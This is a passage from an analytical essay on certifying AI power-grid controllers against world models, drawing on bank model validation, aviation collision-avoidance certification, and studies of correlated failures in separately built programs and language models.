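The case gives some support to the 2026 view of independence, since JPMorgan had the right reporting structure but its review lacked rigour. SR 11-7, issued nine months earlier, had warned that spreadsheets are especially prone to error. But the pressure on the reviewers came from the office that was over its limit, which is a reason to keep people with such a motive further away from them. A grid developer waiting for a certificate would have a similar motive to hurry the approval of a lenient world model, and so would the model's provider if admission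 brought in customers.

### Models whose code the validator cannot see

Banks buy many of their models from vendors, who often keep the code secret. The Federal Reserve and OCC still expected a bank to validate its own use of such a model. They expected the vendor to explain the design, supply test results and state where the model may fail. If the bank could not see the code, it had to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with other models. It also had to keep checking the model against the bank's own results and have a plan in case the vendor went out of business. SR 26-2 retains most of this but drops the contingency plan, and it notes that vendors may also withhold data and methodology. The Prudential Regulation Authority also applies its principles to vendor models, and wants banks to satisfy themselves that these models have been validated to the same standard as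 their own.

Testing a model from outside often misses faults that affect few cases. Suppose a grid model goes wrong only when twenty protective switches are in one particular on-off combination. There are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. A validator who tries a thousand at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the fault, whereas someone reading the code might see in an afternoon that the model treats the switches as unrelated.

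A bank accepts limited access because it is one customer among many and its only alternative is to go without the product. A certifying authority can make access to the code a condition of entry, because a provider it does not admit has no certification business. To protect trade secrets, validators can read the code on the provider's premises, as Florida's reviewers do with private hurricane models. Some providers may stay away, and if only one remains, the authority will have a single reference even if it wanted several. That is a real drawback, but outside testing alone is too weak for a limit of one blackout in a thousand years.

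### Harms too rare to count

Back-testing suits value at risk because every trading day is a test, whereas major blackouts are so rare that they provide almost none. If blackouts happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.001 a year, this chance must be no more than 0.05 when r is 0.001. T must therefore be at least ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000 years without a blackout. If one blackout occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 years.

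A hundred grids would accumulate 3,000 grid-years in three decades, but those years can be pooled only if the grids are alike and fail independently. If they all run the same relay software, a single bad update could black out many of them at once. The controller is also new, so most of the pooled years would come from grids without it.

The records also cannot settle the disagreement between the provider whose figure is 0.0004 and the one whose figure is 0.002. The probability of thirty years without a blackout is 0.988 if the yearly risk is 0.0004 and 0.942 if it is 0.002. The ratio between these probabilities is only 1.05, so thirty years without a blackout is hardly evidence for the lower figure.

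Banks have a milder version of this problem with models that forecast many years ahead. The Federal Reserve and OCC told them to add tests over shorter periods and early-warning measures, but said these do not replace back-testing. For a grid, the equivalent is to test the model on smaller disturbances that might develop into a blackout. Suppose two lines fail together twenty times a year, and one in 20,000 of these double failures spreads across the region, giving a rate of 0.001 blackouts a year. Ten years of records would contain about 200 double failures, enough to estimate how often they happen to within about 14 percent. But if none of the 200 spread, the records would show only that fewer than about 1.5 percent do, which is 300 times the actual rate of one in 20,000.

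That factor of 300 has to come from physics, tests of equipment and arguments about how failures spread. A validator of a rare-event model should therefore spend most of her time on conceptual soundness, whereas a bank could rely on back-testing. She can still do a lot if she has access.

| Check | Access the validator needs |
|---|---|
| Compare predicted and recorded line trips, frequency dips and double failures | The raw records, including those the provider discarded |
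| Replay near misses that the provider did not use in building the model | A frozen copy of the model and a source of unpublished incidents |
| Alter doubtful assumptions, singly and together | A full list of assumptions and the ability to change them |
| Look for missing hazards and common causes of failure | The code, the equipment records and the modellers themselves |
| Test how real relays respond to a faulty update | The equipment, or the manufacturer's raw results |
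| Rebuild a critical part of the model from scratch | Documentation complete enough to work from |

Near misses are better for replay than famous blackouts, because every grid modeller knows the famous ones and may have adjusted the model to reproduce them. Rebuilding part of a model is a reasonable test, since the Prudential Regulation Authority already expects banks to document their models well enough that an independent expert could replicate the results.

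A provider may offer a safety margin instead of better evidence. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that an extreme point on a wrongly estimated distribution may not be cautious. For example, in the model that treats twenty relays as independent, raising each relay's chance of failure tenfold, to 0.01 a year, raises the chance that all twenty fail in the same year to only 10⁻⁴⁰, far below the 0.0005 for a shared software fault.

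### An admission checklist

Banking supervisors wrote their guidance for companies that check models for their own use. An authority that admits outside providers needs stricter terms, and for the grid they might look like this:

1. The provider states which grid and which harms the model covers, and over what range of weather, demand and equipment. The authority accepts no harm bound from outside that range.
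2. The validator has had no part in building the model, has no financial tie to the provider or to any developer who will use it, and reports directly to the authority. Her fee is the same whatever she concludes.
3. She can run and alter a frozen copy of the model, read its code, and see the data, the discarded records and the reasons for discarding them.
4. She reproduces the provider's main results from that copy without the provider's help.
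5. For frequent events such as line trips, the model's predictions fall within error limits that the authority set before the test.
6. For major blackouts, the provider sets out every step from the first failure to the loss of supply, and says whether each probability rests on records, physics, equipment tests or judgement.
7. The validator lists every assumption that, alone or with one other, could move the harm bound of a test controller across 0.001.
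8. The provider reports each harm bound with and without safety margins and expert adjustments.
9. The provider declares what data, code and assumptions its model shares with models already admitted, and with the developers' own training simulators.
10. The authority answers each of the validator's objections in writing before it admits the model, and keeps a record of anyone who asked for a faster decision.
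11. After admission, the provider compares predictions with grid records every month, and an independent party holds a working copy of the model in case the provider closes.

No provider is likely to fully satisfy the sixth item, because some of the probabilities will rest on judgement. Under SR 11-7, banks that lack the data to validate a model must document the gap, tell the people who rely on the results and add other safeguards. If a model has serious faults, they may use it only under tight limits until they correct the faults, and must reject it if they cannot.

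An authority could do the same with a provider whose harm bound depends heavily on how often relay software fails. It might admit that provider's model only for grids whose substations use relays from several manufacturers, so that no single update could disable them all.

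## How aviation certifies systems against models

Aviation authorities have approved airborne collision avoidance systems against a world model for decades, because mid-air collisions, like major blackouts, are too rare to provide enough data. These systems are a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Airliners carry TCAS II, which follows fixed rules. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, within the last minute before a possible collision, issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off, called a resolution advisory. A newer system, ACAS Xa, gives similar advisories but looks them up in a table that its designers computed in advance by optimisation.

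Flight tests can cover only a few situations, so authorities also rely on simulations of millions of close encounters. The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come near each other.

### Building an encounter model from radar tracks

*A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory built encounter models using data from 130 radars. Its researchers searched the recordings for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to be involved, and found about 1,600 a day. From each track they extracted quantities such as airspeed, turn rate and climb rate.

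The model has to give the probability of each possible next movement. Listing every combination of movements would require hundreds of millions of probabilities, far more than the recordings could support. The laboratory therefore used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. In one of its networks, an aircraft's next climb rate depends on its current climb rate, altitude and class of airspace, but not on its airspeed. The probabilities can then be found by counting. If aircraft in one altitude band and airspace class were level at 10,000 moments, and had begun to climb by the next time step in 200 of them, the model gives that change a probability of 0.02.

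A network with too few arrows leaves out real connections, and one with too many has too little data to estimate each parameter well. Kochenderfer and colleagues compared networks using a score based on how likely each was to have produced the recorded tracks. For aircraft flying without air traffic control, the best-scoring network had 9,296 parameters, compared with 16 for a network with no arrows and 7,651,840 for a fully connected one.

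The European model, CREME, follows the same design. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022) built it from over 12 million flight hours of radar data covering nine countries, and describe it in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*. To generate an encounter, the program first draws the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, the angle at which they approach, and the speed of each. It then draws their movements second by second from that point, backward for about a minute and forward for about ten seconds.

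Some steps depend on judgement. When a pilot in the recorded data had followed an advisory, an algorithm removed the manoeuvre to estimate what would have happened without it. Dean and colleagues also assumed that when two aircraft passed within half a nautical mile (about 3,000 feet) horizontally, only luck had kept them from passing within 500 feet. They adjusted all these encounters to fall within 500 feet, which gave them thousands of dangerous cases to learn from instead of a handful. The assumption is reasonable for systems that only tell pilots to climb or descend, but it would not suit drones that also avoid each other by turning, so Dean and colleagues dropped it for the drone version of the model.

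### Computing the risk ratio

The simulator runs every encounter twice, with and without the collision avoidance system. It counts near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The risk ratio is the number with the system divided by the number without it.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision without the system. With the system, 70 of those still do, and 30 encounters that would have been harmless become near-collisions because of its advisories. The risk ratio is (70 + 30)/2,000, or 5 percent. The 70 encounters contribute 3.5 percentage points of unresolved risk, and the 30 contribute 1.5 points of induced risk, which the system itself creates.

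The overall risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 50 percent in vertical chases, where both aircraft climb or descend together, and 1 percent in all other encounters. If chases account for 2 percent of the near-collisions that would occur without the system, the overall ratio is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or about 2 percent. If they account for 6 percent, it is about 3.9 percent. Two encounter models can therefore produce ratios that differ by a factor of two for the same system, even if each individual encounter has the same outcome in both.

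A ratio does cancel errors that scale both counts equally. If the model makes all encounters twice as frequent as they really are, both counts double and the ratio stays the same. The grid authority's limit of 0.001 blackouts a year is an absolute probability, so the same mistake would double the harm bound. Aviation's success with encounter models is therefore weaker evidence for absolute harm bounds than for comparing a new controller with an existing one.

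### American and European results

Encounter models have improved a great deal since MITRE, an American research organisation, built one in 1984 that used 1,683 encounters and represented only vertical movement. Later models added turns but allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension, so an aircraft could start to descend but could not then climb again. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that real aircraft often manoeuvred several times, which is harder for a collision avoidance system because its tracking lags behind. Taking more samples from the older models would not have tested how a system handles these repeated manoeuvres.

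MIT Lincoln Laboratory published its probability tables. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) added nine models for gliders, balloons, skydivers and other traffic that radar tracks poorly, using more than 96,000 satellite-navigation tracks, many of which pilots had uploaded for competitions. According to the laboratory's *Sense and Avoid Modeling and Simulation, focusing on Airspace Encounter Models* (2025), several of its models and simulators are now open source.

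EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, judged American and European traffic different enough to need separate encounter models. Its assessment of ACAS Xa for the European regulator, *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), used CREME encounters equivalent to more than 1,000 years of European traffic, which included 3,835 near-collisions when no avoidance system was used. The ranges below depend on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position.

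| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio in all airspace | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio when both aircraft have a system but one pilot ignores it | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both have a system | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory to change course | 97% | 85% |
| Advisories in 12 million recorded flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |

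ACAS Xa was better overall but slightly worse in one altitude band. EUROCONTROL traced the difference to vertical chases in which ACAS Xa induced near-collisions. It still recommended acceptance, because the loss was small compared with the overall gain, and asked for the system to be monitored in service. EUROCONTROL had deliberately looked for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse. This is a sensible way to use a second model, because an authority that looked only at the average would have missed this weakness.

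The Europeans relied on American tests, rather than repeating them, for encounters among three or more aircraft and for most of the tracking software, where they saw little regional difference. A grid authority could divide the work similarly, using common equations for power lines and separate models of local weather and demand.

### How independent the cross-checks were

Before EUROCONTROL used CREME, other organisations ran the model's encounters in their own simulators. Egis Avia, a French consultancy, examined 2.2 million encounters in 2019, and its comments led Dean and colleagues to correct the share in which an aircraft levels off. Lincoln Laboratory examined 800,000 and prompted a correction to the share with extreme climb and descent rates. CREME still contains fewer level-offs than the radar data.

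But neither checker was fully independent, because Egis Avia had helped develop the modelling tools and Lincoln Laboratory had designed the American model on which CREME is based. A separate simulator can expose implausible encounters, but people who contributed to a model's design are less likely to question its basic assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the standard pilot responds to a first advisory after five seconds, always with the same acceleration. *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, by Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, let pilots' reactions and sensor errors vary during each encounter. The usual method often gave lower near-collision probabilities than this one. Pilot behaviour also affected the results much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

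van Beek (2021), in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, a master's thesis at Delft, reached a similar conclusion from encounters she constructed herself. Uncertainty in sensors and pilots significantly changed the probability of a near-collision. ACAS Xa usually had lower probabilities than TCAS II but was more sensitive to some of these settings, such as the average delay before a pilot acts. She and EUROCONTROL used versions of the same simulator, so a change of assumptions can matter even when the software stays the same. If every grid provider used the same standard human dispatcher, separate models of the wires would not correct a mistake about how quickly dispatchers react.

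Designers can tune a system to the flaws of a simulator, or of any fixed model, so Stroeve wants the approving authority to use sufficiently independent methods. This matters particularly for ACAS Xa, whose advisories are optimised against a probabilistic model of pilots and aircraft.

### The reversal flaw in TCAS II

A vertical chase can begin when two aircraft at the same height receive opposite advisories and one pilot doesn't follow theirs. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev received a TCAS advisory to climb and the Boeing received one to descend, but a controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

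Version 7.0 of TCAS II could in principle reverse the Boeing's advisory to a climb, but EUROCONTROL reports that it often failed to reverse advisories in this kind of encounter. European researchers had drafted a correction before the accident. Later European and US studies examined the flaw, and the estimated risk in European airspace exceeded what authorities tolerate for catastrophic failures caused by equipment. Version 7.1 monitors whether the other aircraft is complying and reverses the advisory in time. European law required it in new aircraft from 2012 and in existing ones by December 2015.

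EUROCONTROL also built an encounter model that produces only vertical chases, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used it to test avoidance logic. A general model contains few such encounters, so they have little effect on its average. The European work thus added a difficult test as well as a second estimate of the same average. For the grid, an equivalent would be a model that produces only disturbances in which relays at many substations fail together.

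### Why the avoidance logic is standardised

Europe and the United States use different encounter models, but manufacturers on both continents implement the same avoidance logic. The main reason is that two aircraft have to choose complementary manoeuvres. If one climbs, the other must descend or stay level, so two aircraft with excellent systems could still collide if both chose to climb. Each system transmits its choice to the other, and a rule determines which aircraft gives way if they choose at the same moment.

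The standards cover much more than this exchange. According to Stroeve, the TCAS II standard sets out the system's logic over 744 pages. The ACAS Xa standard defines 362 algorithms, and the American standards body RTCA distributes the table of advisories as data. The standard does not describe the model and scoring that generated the table, so manufacturers can reproduce the logic but cannot reconstruct how its designers arrived at it.

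Collision-avoidance systems are easier to make compatible if they use identical logic, but identical logic is not necessary. TCAS II and ACAS Xa choose their advisories by different methods and can still coordinate, and EUROCONTROL tested mixed pairs. Coordination does require a message between aircraft and a common rule for settling conflicts. Neighbouring grid controllers would likewise need a common rule for sharing power in an emergency, but not the same world model. Fully standardising the logic also put the reversal flaw into every aircraft that used version 7.0.

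### Who checks the software, and who checks the checking tool

Encounter models test whether the avoidance logic works. A manufacturer must also show that its software implements the logic correctly, and the usual standard is DO-178C, which RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It ranks software from level A, where a fault could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, where a fault has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which require independence. For verification, this means that someone other than an item's developer must check it. That person may work for the same company, so the requirement is closer to banking's separation of roles than to outside validation.

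Engineers often check programs with software tools, and a faulty tool can let a faulty program pass. A companion standard, DO-330, covers how to qualify these tools when nobody verifies their output separately. How strict the qualification is depends on what an error in the tool could cause.

| Possible effect of a fault in the tool | Example | Qualification for level A software |
|---|---|---|
| It puts an error into the aircraft's software | A program that writes flight code | Level 1, the strictest |
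| It misses an error, and its result has replaced other checks | A proof tool that lets engineers skip some tests | Level 4 |
| It misses an error, but its result has replaced nothing else | A program that runs routine tests | Level 5 |

A world model used only to certify the grid controller cannot put an error into the controller, but it can fail to reveal one. If the authority accepts the proof in place of long trials on the grid, the model fits the second row. A user can qualify a level 5 tool largely by testing it from outside, but level 4 also requires access to evidence from the tool's maker about its requirements and development. If the developer also used the world model to train the controller, the model would have shaped the controller, and the first row would be the safer comparison.

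DO-330 covers only part of the problem. Qualification shows that a tool meets its stated requirements for a particular use. A grid model could meet every requirement and still omit the shared relay fault if nobody had listed it. The authority would need both tool qualification for the model's software and, for its description of the grid, the kind of validation banks practise.

### Competing simulators and one published test

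Aviation's closest equivalent to competing suppliers of an accepted world model is the companies that build flight simulators for pilot training, such as CAE and FlightSafety International. Regulators qualify each simulator against published criteria. The maker runs a long series of manoeuvres on it and compares the results with validation data, mostly from flights of the real aircraft. In a normal take-off under American rules, for example, the simulated airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the recorded value, the pitch angle within 1.5 degrees and the height within 20 feet. Pilots also fly the simulator to judge whether it behaves like the aircraft, and operators repeat the tests throughout its life.

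This arrangement lets companies compete on price and design while meeting the same minimum standard. It works because a test pilot can fly the aircraft through a stall or an engine failure and record what happens, whereas nobody will deliberately black out a region to validate a grid model. The method could still suit the parts of a grid model that predict line flows or the response to a lost generator, because records of these are plentiful.

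Even good simulators from competing makers can share a flaw, because the makers often depend on the aircraft manufacturer for data and software. In May 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing acknowledged that it had needed to correct software for the aircraft's simulators. The software did not correctly reproduce some flight conditions, including the heavy force needed to turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. A simulator from a different maker would have had the same flaw if it used the same software package.

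### Separately written flight controls

Airbus and Boeing made different choices about software diversity in their electronic flight controls. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, Airbus used two types of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written software. Each computer also has one channel that gives commands and another that monitors it, and the two channels run different software. A mistake in one program is therefore less likely to disable all the controls.

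Boeing considered having separate teams write the software for the 777, which entered service in 1995, but gave up the idea. Its engineers explained that the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. The 777 instead has three primary flight computers, each with three different processors. All nine processors run software from the same source code, translated into machine instructions by different compilers. This protects against faults in processors and compilers, but a mistake in the source code would be present in all nine processors.

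Regulators accepted both designs, and both aircraft have good safety records. We cannot tell from those records which choice was better, because the aircraft differ in many other ways. Laboratory experiments on separately written programs are more informative. But an accident in 2008 shows a limit of the Airbus approach. A faulty sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent bursts of false data about the angle of the wing to the airflow. The flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators traced the computers' response to a weakness in the specified algorithm for filtering the data. Separately written programs can share such a weakness, even if each is written correctly, because they follow the same specification.

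So separate code is the least important kind of difference between world models. Two providers of power grid models could write their code independently and still both treat relay failures as unrelated because they followed the same textbook.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified employees of an aircraft's manufacturer, who then act on the agency's behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing's employees did much of this work, and the FAA delegated more of it as the project went on.

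The Boeing 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated it, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator in 2012. Several Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

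Boeing also gave MCAS more power during development, and an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how it worked. Two failures in the certification matter for world models. The safety assessment contained a bad assumption about human behaviour, and people who knew of contrary evidence worked for the company that wanted approval. A grid authority could delegate routine calculations to a provider, but it should receive unfavourable test results directly from whoever produces them.

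Foreign regulators had not caught the problem either. Under agreements between regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied heavily on the FAA's findings when it approved the aircraft in 2017. A second approval adds little if the second authority does not test the first one's conclusions.

The authorities acted more independently after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, EASA the next day and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then reviewed the flight controls itself, ran its own test flights and asked Boeing to develop an additional source of sensor information. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, EASA in January 2021 and China in December 2021. Politics may have affected some of these dates. But EASA's separate review led it to request a design change, which it had not done when it relied on American findings.

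### Standards for machine learning

Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace every piece of code to a requirement. That is difficult for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set in training. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE began work on a joint standard for such systems, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It initially covers only systems that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. Its main additions to existing practice are requirements on the training data and a precise description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

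The standard was still a draft in November 2025, when EASA opened its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment until February 2026. The proposed rules covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. A controller that dispatches a grid every five minutes without waiting for a person would be one of those more autonomous systems.

Both efforts deal mainly with learned components used in an aircraft or on the ground, whereas a learned world model supplies the evidence on which an authority approves something else. Requirements on data and operating conditions would still be useful for such a model. But an authority that wanted to certify controllers against one today would itself have to combine these requirements with tool qualification and independent validation.

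## Testing whether a second provider adds safety

When a grid controller passes under world models from two companies, the second pass adds assurance only if the second model would have caught an unsafe controller that the first missed. Separate ownership does not guarantee this. Software engineers have studied the same question since the late 1970s in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer compares the outputs. They have since worked out some of the mathematics and run experiments.

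### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument using a reactor protection system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown. Similarly, if an authority requires a controller to pass under two world models, a dangerous controller gets through only if both models miss the danger.

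Treat each unsafe controller that a developer might submit as one case, and say that a world model fails on it if the model's harm bound lets the controller pass. The difficulty of a case, t, is the share of all the models that competent teams might build that would fail on it. If two teams work without contact, they fail independently on any given case, so both fail with probability t × t. Across all cases, the probability that both fail is the average of t²:

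E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

E[t] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a single model. The first term is therefore the product of the two failure rates. The second term, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It is never negative, so on average two separately built models fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and more often unless every case is equally hard.

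Suppose t, the chance that a model fails on a given unsafe controller, is 0.001 for 90 percent of unsafe controllers and 0.091 for the other 10 percent, perhaps those that rely on substations with identical relay software. The average of t is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091, so each model fails on 1 percent of cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01 percent. But the rate at which both fail is the average of t², which is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.008281, or about 0.083 percent. That is about 8 times as high. If the first model has failed, the case has a 91 percent chance of being one of the hard ones, and the second model's chance of failing rises from 1 percent to about 8 percent.

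The second model is still useful because it catches about 92 percent of the unsafe controllers that the first one misses. But the authority would be wrong to multiply the two failure rates and claim one miss in 10,000. It also can't correct the figure by looking up the variance, because measuring the variance would require many separately built models of the same grid. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that someone has to measure the pair's reliability directly.

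### Choosing a different method

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both teams find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to teams that deliberately work in different ways, as Airbus's did on flight-control software. If method A has difficulty t_A and method B has difficulty t_B, the probability that both fail is

E[t_A × t_B] = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the table, each method again has a difficulty of 0.091 on its hardest 10 percent of cases and 0.001 on the rest, and only the overlap between the two sets of hardest cases changes.

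| Cases that are hard for both methods | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same cases) | 0.000829 | 8.3 times as high |
| 5% | 0.000424 | 4.2 times as high |
| 1% | 0.000100 | The same |
| None | 0.000019 | About one fifth |

For the power grid, one provider might simulate the equipment using physics and test real relays, while another trains a statistical model on decades of outage records. The physical model may predict dispatchers' behaviour poorly, and the statistical one will be weak on events that have never happened. This pair is more promising than two statistical models from rival companies.

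Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, even though the mathematics allows one. They also caution that a different method may be a worse one. If method B fails often enough on the cases where A fails, two models built with A are safer than one built with each. So an authority has good reason to recruit a provider for its unusual method, but it can't assume that the method has worked.

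### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment on independence. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the outputs with those of another program they had tested thoroughly.

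The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. If their failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255 cases, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

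Some of the shared mistakes were simple. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in each of those 37 cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred at both universities, even though the students worked 2,000 miles apart.

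Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had not followed a disciplined process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study of six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than any rate the UCLA group had published. The six-program study had reported no failure rates, so it had not tested independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults is not enough to test independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs written by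 a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

The reply is convincing on independence. The critics' objection about size is stronger, because short programs written by students are weak evidence of how strongly failures would be correlated across large industrial models. Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the program they had studied.

The experiment also supports using several versions, since the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004 when three programs voted. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An authority certifies with a particular pair of models, so it needs to know how that pair behaves.

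### When AI systems build the models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Across a million test cases, there were 429 on which two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of three, compared with about 19 for the students' programs. However, 68 percent of the groups never failed.

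Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, if an authority defined a blackout vaguely, every provider might misread the definition in the same way.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by 12 language models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent. This was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

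These results matter for certification because AI systems may eventually write much of a world model. Two grid providers might each ask a language model to list the ways a failure can spread. If both language models were trained on the same textbooks and incident reports, both lists may leave out the relay software.

Language models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while picking randomly among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

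*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. With that expected agreement removed, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. If both grid providers choose the most capable AI system they can get, they may have similar blind spots even if they buy from different laboratories.

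Choosing a second model from another family also helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, reading each judgement from the model's internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, both models still accepted the same false statement 8.9 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 9.8 percent for pairs within a family. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. How often two models fail together depends on each one's accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors, so a provider with an unusual but inaccurate AI system may add little safety.

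Correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a larger group fails together, because some causes affect every member at once. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and also reports a test of 67 models from 21 companies on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1 percent.

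None of these studies tested world models. They used questions, short programs and true-or-false statements, often with error rates far above the 1 or 2 percent that an authority might tolerate. A provider's engineers and equipment tests would also add knowledge that language models lack. The numbers therefore do not apply directly to world models, but they do undermine the assumption that two companies using different AI systems will make independent errors. A provider that claims its errors are independent should have to supply evidence for this.

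### Counting how many models there really are

Climate scientists face this problem because they combine results from dozens of models, many of which share code. Norway's NorESM took much of its atmosphere code from an American model, and Australia's ACCESS took its from the British Met Office. In 2013, Reto Knutti and colleagues drew a family tree of climate models based on how much their simulated temperature and rainfall patterns differed. Models that shared code tended to fall on the same branch, even when different institutes had built them. In 2023, Peter Kuma and colleagues used the models' documentation instead and traced 167 models back to 12 main families.

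In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 climate models in simulating the twentieth century. They estimated that the effective number of models was about eight, meaning that the 24 provided about as much separate information as eight independent models would. Comparing errors is important because two accurate models will produce similar output, and an authority should not penalise them for both being right.

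Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied a simple formula for the effective number to language models. If n models have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best single member 71.8 percent. At the same correlation, three grid providers would be worth 1.7, and no number of providers could be worth more than 2.6.

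A family tree helps an authority avoid paying for the same model twice, but the effective number of independent models can be too reassuring for certification. In the earlier example with easy and hard controllers, the error correlation is only 0.07. By the formula, the two models are equivalent to 1.86 independent ones, close to full independence, yet they fail together 8 times as often as independent models would. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random error. When failures are rare, even a small correlation can account for most of the joint failures, so the authority also needs the joint failure rate.

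### One good model or two cheaper ones

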